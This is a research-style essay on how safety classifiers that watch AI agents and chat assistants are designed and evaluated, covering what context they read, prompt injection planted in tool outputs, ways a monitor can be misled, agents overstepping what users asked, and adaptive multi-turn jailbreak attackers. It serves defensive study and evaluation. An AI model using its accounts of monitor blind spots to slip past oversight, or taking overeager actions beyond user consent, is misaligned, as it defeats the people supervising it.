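Without tool outputs, the classifier can still block this refund, whatever the assistant's reason for choosing another account, because the customer asked for the money to go back to the card. But if the assistant had proposed refunding order 5517 to the card, the tool calls would look the same whether the identity check had passed or failed, so the classifier could not distinguish the real customer from an impostor.

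The full input contains every fact, but the failed check takes up only 1.5% of it, and the planted note is there too.

Replacing tool outputs with short versions removes most of their length. If a language model writes the short versions, as in Anthropic's hierarchical summaries of computer use, a note planted in the outputs can influence that model instead of the classifier. Ordinary software avoids this by copying known fields into a fixed phrase such as "identity check: failed". That works for a database with predictable fields, but not for an arbitrary web page.

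Marking tool outputs by source keeps the text and tells the classifier where each passage came from. The marks should be based on who wrote each passage, not which tool delivered it. For example, a single result may contain order numbers from a shop's own database and a delivery note written by a stranger. Marking the whole result as trusted would present the note as trustworthy, while marking it all as untrusted would cast doubt on the order numbers. Even correct marks help only if the classifier takes them into account, which a language model may fail to do.

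Some faults are omissions of required steps. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) observes that guard models for agents mostly look for forbidden actions. If the shop's assistant had skipped the identity check altogether, the list of calls alone would show the omission, provided that the policy requires the check and no earlier call has dropped out of the input.

### What the auto mode classifier reads

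Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a design that deliberately withholds tool outputs from the classifier. Claude Code is a coding agent that edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. It used to ask the user before most such actions, and users accepted 93% of the requests. In auto mode, the classifier decides instead. It checks shell commands, web requests and other riskier actions, but not file reads and edits inside the project.

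The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's messages to the user or any tool results. Anthropic removes the agent's text so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly approved an action. The exchange classifier, by contrast, needs the assistant's words because those words may themselves be harmful.

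Anthropic removes the tool results mainly as a defense against prompt injection, and argues that the classifier rarely needs them. If a file contains instructions to send the user's passwords to an outside address and the agent tries to do so, the classifier can block the attempt without seeing the file, because the user never asked the agent to send them.

Without tool outputs, the classifier loses what Anthropic calls provenance. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found the job's name in a query result or made it up. The shop's order 5518 raises the same problem.

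Another classifier, a probe, scans tool outputs before they reach the agent and adds a warning when they look like an attempt to take over the agent's behaviour. A successful attack would have to get past the probe and then mislead the agent into making a tool call that looks acceptable to a classifier that never saw the attacker's text.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a one-word answer and leans towards blocking. If it blocks, the second stage reasons about the same input and makes the final decision.

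| Test set | Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic employees | harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% corresponds to nine missed actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" doesn't authorize overwriting the project's history. Reading tool results would probably not have prevented these errors, because they came from misreading the user's messages.

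At a false alarm rate of 0.4% per action, about a third of sessions with 100 checked actions would have at least one false alarm if the errors were independent. Anthropic limits the disruption by letting the agent continue after a block and look for a safer method. The system stops and asks the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total.

Anthropic also tested adding the agent's messages and the tool results, which lowered performance on the overeager actions. Anthropic suggests that a shorter transcript is easier to read and leaves the agent less room to influence the decision. When the classifier saw only the tool calls, it had the fewest misses but blocked things the user had plainly asked for. This is the most direct published evidence on the question, but it is thin. Anthropic gives no figures for the alternatives, and the test set is small. It also added the messages and the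 results together, so the results alone may have done no harm.

### Adding facts without adding results

Anthropic has since given the classifier more context without giving it raw tool results. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, part of the Claude Code documentation, the classifier requests that Claude Code itself sends include CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the project, but leave out tool results and read-only lookups. In some sessions, Anthropic's servers now review the actions instead.

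Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself runs a status check and tells the classifier whether there is any. Developers can also attach a note to a tool result, and the classifier reads the note as coming from the application. In the shop, the note "identity check failed" would close the largest gap in the calls-only design.

The remaining gaps in the classifier's input cause some predictable blocks. If a command deletes a folder whose name is stored in a variable, and the input doesn't show the variable's value, the classifier blocks the command and the agent has to repeat it with the full name written out. The classifier also has to find any limits the user has set, such as "don't push", in the transcript at every check. Anthropic warns that such a limit can be lost when the software summarizes the conversation to save space.

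Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports evidence that the extra facts help. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it information such as whether a code repository is public and whether it has uncommitted changes. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

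The same post compares the classifier with 1,053 paid testers, who each received one request to approve a clearly dangerous command. They refused 13.6% of the commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual.

A third result provides little evidence about the classifier. In auto mode, three Claude models each faced 720 prompt-injection attempts, and none succeeded. But with the safeguards switched off, the average success rate was only 0.09%. At that rate, 720 attempts would produce fewer than one success on average, even without a classifier.

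### Other companies' choices

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a division of labor similar to Anthropic's. A second model checks whether each action that Chrome's browsing agent proposes serves the user's goal. This model receives only metadata about the action, never raw web content. A separate classifier checks each page for planted instructions. The post gives no error rates.

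OpenAI includes tool results for Codex, its coding agent. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a reviewer model receives a compact transcript with the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also run read-only checks to confirm facts instead of relying on the transcript, though it rarely does.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that this reviewer rejected 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. It also rejected 99.3% of prompt-injection cases in three attack categories, and 90.2% across all categories. It approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. These figures don't show that OpenAI's input works better than Anthropic's, because the companies used different models and test sets, and Anthropic's overeager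 actions were real. OpenAI's testers also found cases where the reviewer could be misled into approving commands, but the post does not say whether text in tool results was the cause.

*Inside Conversation Defense* (Luque Pérez, 2026) describes the guard used by Parloa, which sells voice agents for customer service. This is a vendor's account of its own product, and the figures come from its own tests. At every turn, the guard reads the whole conversation as a structured document that marks the caller's words as "untrusted" and the agent's replies and short summaries of tool calls as "trusted". The software also neutralizes any characters in the caller's words that could act as a mark, so callers cannot forge one.

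Suppose a caller says a supervisor has already verified them and asks for the full social security number on file. The guard can look for a trusted event that confirms the verification, and it won't find one.

The classifier's detection rate for attempts to switch roles was 11.6 percentage points higher with the marked format than with plain JSON. That comparison changed both the format and the marks, so the marks may account for only part of the gain. Marking the agent's replies as trusted also carries a risk that Anthropic's design avoids. If a caller persuades the agent to say "you're verified", the false statement becomes trusted evidence.

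Parloa also replaced raw tool results with short event summaries, which cut the number of tokens by about 40% and the median delay by about half. The post does not report how accuracy changed. Luque Pérez adds that raw results would give attackers a template for convincing fakes. The post's example summary, "SSN verification tool called", records that the check ran but not its outcome. In the shop example, that wording would hide the failed check just as leaving out the result would.

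On 1,803 test conversations, the guard caught 91.2% of violations. It also wrongly flagged 4.7% of legitimate callers, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it adds no friction. Most of the violations it missed came from callers who mentioned, in conversational language, something the system had supposedly already done.

### Guard models trained on tool use

Guards for chat can fail badly on tool calls. Mou and colleagues trained a guard called TS-Guard on records of agents using tools. It predicts in turn whether the user's request is harmful, whether the proposed call is linked to an attack by a third party, and whether the call is safe. During training, each correct prediction adds a third of the full reward.

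The table shows results on two test sets that TS-Guard was not trained on. The harm comes from the user's request in AgentHarm and from instructions planted in tool outputs in AgentDojo. The false-positive rates are calculated from the published recall, accuracy and number of cases.

| Guard | AgentHarm recall | AgentHarm false-positive rate | AgentDojo recall | AgentDojo false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
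| Llama Guard 3 | 81.3% | 18% | 21.9% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 85.0% | 31% | 1.7% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 96.2% | 78% | 100% | 62% |
| TS-Guard | 97.0% | 46% | 89.5% | 7% |

The two chat guards recognize most harmful requests, but they miss most or nearly all of the unsafe calls when the user's request is harmless. GPT-4o catches all of those calls but also flags most of the safe ones. TS-Guard does far better on AgentDojo, but on AgentHarm it still flags almost half of the safe calls, perhaps because many of them are harmless steps in a harmful task.

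Other guards differ in when they judge. *AgentDoG* describes models with four to eight billion parameters that read a complete record of actions and results and decide whether anything unsafe happened at any point, so they suit later review. *StepGuard* (2026) trains a guard to judge individual steps, as TS-Guard does, which suits a check before each call.

The test data can hide this difference. *ATBench* (2026), a collection of complete tool-using conversations, has one safety label per conversation and none for individual steps, so a good score doesn't show that a guard would have flagged the problem before the harmful action. *UniGuard* (2026) uses ATBench to test a guard with 0.6 billion parameters on agent formats that the guard had not seen in training.

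A detector that reads the agent's internal activations, as in *Agent Safety From Within* (2026), cannot easily exclude tool outputs, because the agent has already read them.

No published ablation seems to run one of these trained guards on the same conversations with and without the tool results. TS-Guard's lead over the chat guards could come from its training, its three-part question or its use of those results, and the comparison cannot separate these effects.

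## How can the choices be compared fairly?

Few researchers have tested one classifier on the same conversations while changing only how the context is represented. Without such tests, designers tend to compare scores from different papers, but those scores depend on much more than the context representation.

Results for the same defense can vary widely between studies. Ma and colleagues found that THRD, which rereads the history at every turn, cut the success rate of the automated attack X-Teaming on Llama-3-8B from 86.7% to 1.6%. Lin, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions*, ran the same attack on the same assistant and found that THRD cut the rate only from 77.6% to 45.9%. The two teams used different collections of harmful requests and may have set up the attack or the defense differently. The 44-point gap between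 the two final rates could mask almost any difference between a window and a summary.

The choice of guard model also affects the comparison. Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026), in *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, ran two guards on 8,057 harmful conversations from the study by Husieva and Alvarez. Llama Guard 3 flagged 11.5% of them and ShieldGemma 12.8%, but both flagged only 255 of the same conversations, about twice as many as two unrelated guards would share by chance. If one paper tests a summary with Llama Guard and another tests a window with ShieldGemma, we can learn little about summaries and windows by comparing their scores.

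False-positive rates can also measure different things. Subramanian and colleagues report 5.5% for a single verdict on each finished conversation. Lin and colleagues report 12.3%, but they count a harmless conversation as a false positive if any turn triggers an alarm.

### Attempts and successes

The ranking of two classifiers can reverse depending on whether a data set labels every attempt to elicit harmful content as harmful or only the successful ones. Suppose a test set has 800 harmless conversations and 200 attempts, 50 of which succeeded. One classifier detects harmful text in the replies. It flags 45 of the successful attempts, 10 of the failed ones and 8 harmless conversations. The other detects the user's aim. It flags 40 successful attempts, 120 failed ones and 8 harmless conversations.

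| Classifier | Recall, all attempts count as harmful | False-positive rate | Recall, only successes count as harmful | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacts to harmful replies | 27.5% | 1.0% | 90% | 1.9% |
| Recognizes the user's aim | 80% | 1.0% | 80% | 13.5% |

Success labels therefore favor representations that keep the assistant's replies, while attempt labels favor those that keep evidence of what the user wants, such as the angry man's opening.

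Success is also hard to label. Subramanian and colleagues asked two people to read the 182 test conversations that their automated process had labeled unsafe. Both readers agreed with the label in 117 cases, and neither did in 48. A classifier that flagged only the 117 conversations that both readers considered unsafe would have a recall of 64.3% against the automatic labels. The researchers also had the assistants rewrite their replies and asked two language models to judge the results. One judge found 99 of the 182 conversations unsafe, and the other found 51.

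A success label applies only to the assistant that was tested, since another model might refuse the same messages. An attempt label avoids this problem but requires knowing the user's aim, which is easy for invented conversations and often impossible for real ones. A good test set includes both labels so that recall can be reported for each.

### Changing only the input

The cleanest comparison gives a single guard that accepts text the same conversations in different forms: the latest turn, a window of recent turns, the full transcript, a running summary or an intent estimate. Researchers should adapt the instructions and threshold to each form. Otherwise, a guard set up for complete requests may do badly on fragments for reasons unrelated to missing context, as may have happened in Qiu and Li's test of JDPI.

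A recurrent state is not text, so it needs its own network. The fair control is the same kind of network, trained on the same data but without access to the earlier turns. Lin and colleagues come close to this with RECAST, a forecaster that tries to predict a harmful reply before it happens. RECAST encodes each exchange as a vector and combines two views of the history, one of recent exchanges and one that stores information from the whole conversation in a few memory slots. It then estimates the probability π(h) that the assistant will first fail in h turns. The risk score covers the next three turns:

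R = π(1) + π(2) + π(3)

RECAST raises an alarm when R reaches a threshold. The researchers removed each view in turn and also trained simpler networks on the same data.

| Network | Harmful conversations with an alarm before the first failure | Harmless conversations with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| RECAST | 88.3% | 12.3% |
| RECAST without the long-term view | 80.8% | 18.3% |
| RECAST without the recent view | 81.3% | 19.4% |
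| Transformer of the same size | 87.4% | 17.9% |
| GRU (recurrent state) | 86.1% | 22.8% |

Removing either view made RECAST worse on both measures, so both views seem to help. The GRU also did worse than the transformer on both measures, but it had only about a quarter as many parameters, so the table can't show whether attention over all the turns beats a recurrent state of equal size.

### Harmless conversations that differ in one early turn

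A fair test matches the harmless conversations to the attacks in length and topic, but even matched conversations can contain shortcuts.

Mishra and colleagues scored their eight-turn twins using only drift, which measures how far a conversation has moved from its opening request. The ROC-AUC was 0.992 for harmful instructions split into pieces, 1.000 for users who gradually wear down refusals, and 0.000 for personal details that add up. A value of 0.000 separates the twins as completely as 1.000, because every harmless conversation ranked above every harmful one. Drift alone could separate the twins almost perfectly within each type, which suggests that the templates left a trace unrelated to the harm. Before testing a serious design, researchers can look for such traces with crude detectors that count words or use only the last message.

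Most existing twins are also poorly suited to this question because their late turns differ, so a classifier that reads only those turns can often tell the twins apart. Subramanian and colleagues gave a harmful conversation and its twin the same setup, then steered the twin towards a safe goal. Lin and colleagues had a language model find the turns that supported the harmful outcome and rewrite them, along with the turn where the assistant failed.

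To test whether early context matters, the twin conversations should be identical except for one early turn, as with the angry man and the planner of the surprise visit. The assistant's replies should also be identical, since a later reply that mentions the sister would reveal the difference again. A second version could let the assistant answer freely, because a live classifier would also see the clues in the assistant's replies.

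Twins are too difficult to show how often a classifier would flag ordinary users, so the test also needs ordinary chats. These should preferably be real, since synthetic chats made the gradient-based detector GradSafe look far better than it was. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* notes that WildChat, the collection of real chats it used, contains some genuine jailbreaks, so someone should read the flagged chats before counting them as false alarms.

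### Varying the distance

Researchers should also control the distance between the decisive turns. In a 39-turn conversation that ends with the question about a place to stay, they could put the angry message at turn 1, 11, 21, 31 or 37 and fill the other turns with neutral text. With a ten-turn window, which covers turns 30 to 39, the classifier can distinguish the man from his twin only in the last two versions. The full transcript always contains the message, so if recall falls as the message moves earlier, the classifier is failing to connect distant turns. Dilution cannot explain the drop because the total length stays the same. To measure dilution separately, researchers can lengthen the conversation while keeping the distance fixed.

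An average over mostly short conversations would hide these differences. Suppose that in 90 of 100 harmful conversations the decisive turns fit in a five-turn window, and in the other ten they are further apart. The window catches 81 of the 90 and none of the ten, while the full transcript catches 76 of the 90 and six of the ten. Overall recall is 81% for the window and 82% for the full transcript, even though the window misses all ten conversations in which the decisive turns are further apart.

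Lin and colleagues report RECAST's results by conversation length. It warned in time in 79.4% of harmful conversations with up to three turns and 93.2% of those with at least eight. It also flagged 5.3% of the short harmless conversations and 19.3% of the long ones. The overall false-positive rate of 12.3% would be too low an estimate for a designer whose users have long chats. The longest group starts at eight turns, so it shows little about conversations of forty turns.

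Conversation length is only a rough substitute for the distance between a turn and the earlier turns needed to classify it. Measuring that distance requires identifying those earlier turns, and one way to do so is to remove a turn and score the conversation again. In an example about vehicle theft, RECAST's risk score at turn 5 was 0.85. The score fell to 0.004 without turn 3, 0.125 without turn 2 and 0.724 without turn 1. The high score therefore depended mostly on turns that were only two or three turns back.

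Subramanian and colleagues replaced one user turn at a time with a neutral sentence and had the assistant answer the rest of the conversation again. They counted the turn as evidence if the score for unsafe behavior fell by at least 0.25. This method finds the turns that made the assistant fail, which are not always the turns that reveal the user's aim. Replacing the angry man's opening would change none of the assistant's answers, so the method would not count it as evidence.

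Their results also show that a test with matched twins and nearly nine user turns on average may not measure whether a detector uses context. When they removed the layer that relates turns to one another, their detector's average precision rose from 94.5% to 97.5%. Average precision measures how well a detector ranks harmful conversations above harmless ones. A representation could not have scored higher on that test by preserving the connection between distant turns.

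### False alarms and time to detection

Each representation needs its own threshold, chosen on separate harmless conversations so that the same share of them, say 1%, gets at least one alarm. The classifier has to run after every turn during this step, because each check is another chance for a false alarm. The sample must also be large. If about ten of 1,000 harmless conversations get an alarm, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%.

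Recall at that threshold is the main result, but it doesn't show whether the alarm came in time. Researchers report turns to detection for that, and definitions of it vary. For DeepContext it is the number of turns until the alarm, so lower is better. Mishra and colleagues report the number of turns remaining when the alarm sounds, so higher is better. Their measure doesn't account for false alarms, so a classifier that flagged every conversation at the first turn would get the best score. CRA-Net left an average of 1.83 turns and flagged 0.8% of the harmless conversations, while a variant trained to ignore the type of threat left 3.65 turns but flagged 29.2%.

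Lin and colleagues' mean lead of 2.41 turns covers only the conversations in which RECAST warned in time, so it excludes missed attacks. DeepContext's average seems to exclude them too. A better report gives the share of all harmful conversations, including missed ones, flagged at or before each turn. It can also mark the turn when the decisive evidence was complete and, for successful attacks, the turn of the first harmful reply.

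### What the existing tests offer

| Test | Harmful conversations | Length | Supporting turns | Harmless conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TRACE* | 4,000, from five automated attacks | at most 3 to 10 rounds per attempt, depending on the attack | a language model cites the turns behind each sign of manipulation | 2,400 ordinary chats and 600 on sensitive topics |
| Lin and colleagues | 5,000, from three public sources, some lengthened by a language model | from under 4 turns to 8 or more | a language model selects them | 5,000, including rewritten twins |
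| Mishra and colleagues | 600, from templates | 8 user turns | only the turn where the risky pattern starts | 600 twins |
| Subramanian and colleagues | 1,217 in the main set | 8.8 user turns on average | found by replacing turns | 1,217 in the main set and 587 difficult ones |

None of these tests appears to deliberately vary the distance between decisive turns. Mishra and colleagues' templates allow up to 20 turns, but every conversation they published has eight user turns. The sensitive but harmless conversations in *TRACE* have at most four user turns, too few to test whether a long discussion of a difficult subject would eventually cause a false alarm.

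*TRACE* has the most useful labels of the four because it grades every turn using only the conversation up to that point. A designer could use its grades to score a classifier for intent and for harmful requests on the same data. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 assigned the grades, so a classifier based on a similar model might agree with them partly because it makes the same mistakes.

### Attackers who adapt

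Recorded conversations stay the same whatever a new classifier does. They were written for a different system, or for none, while a real user can change course after a refusal. RECAST shows how much this may matter. On recorded conversations, it warned before 88.3% of failures. Doing as well on live attacks, where an alarm ends the conversation, would have cut the average attack success rate from 71.5% to about 8%, but the rate fell only to 45.9%.

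Part of the gap exists because two of the four live attacks were absent from the training data. But even for the two that were included, the rate fell only from 62.2% to 36.6%. These were also standard attacks, not designed to defeat RECAST.

Every representation has a predictable weakness, which a user can exploit after learning which representation is in use. Average recall over all distances is a poor measure of protection against such users, because they will tend to place the evidence where the representation is weakest. The lowest recall in the distance test is a better estimate.

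The next step is to attack the live system and let the attacker respond to each block. *TRACE* did this with seven attacks on an assistant trained to assess the conversation before each reply. The assistant lists signs of manipulation, scores a harmless and a harmful reading of the user's purpose, and decides whether to answer fully, answer cautiously or decline. On average, the attacks succeeded on 14.5% of the harmful goals, compared with 74.9% for the same model without this training. *TRACE* acknowledges that an attacker who knew the list of signs could design requests to avoid them.

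Success rates from live attacks depend on how many tries the attacker gets. In a separate test of single-message attacks, the trained assistant failed on 11.7% of the goals within three attempts, 21.7% within five and 38.3% within ten. *TRACE* therefore also calculates the effort per success, which is the average effort per goal divided by the success rate. If an attack succeeds 75% of the time and uses six turns on average, each success takes eight turns. If a defense lowers the rate to 15% and raises the average to nine turns, each success takes 60 turns, or 7.5 times as many. For the trained assistant, effort per success rose by a factor of 3.1 to 122 across the seven attacks.

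A fair live comparison would give the attacker the same number of attempts and the same knowledge of the design for each representation. The conversations would still differ, because the attacker would adapt to which messages each system blocked. A gap in success rates could show which system protects better, but researchers would still need the fixed pairs to tell whether the gap came from what the classifier could see.
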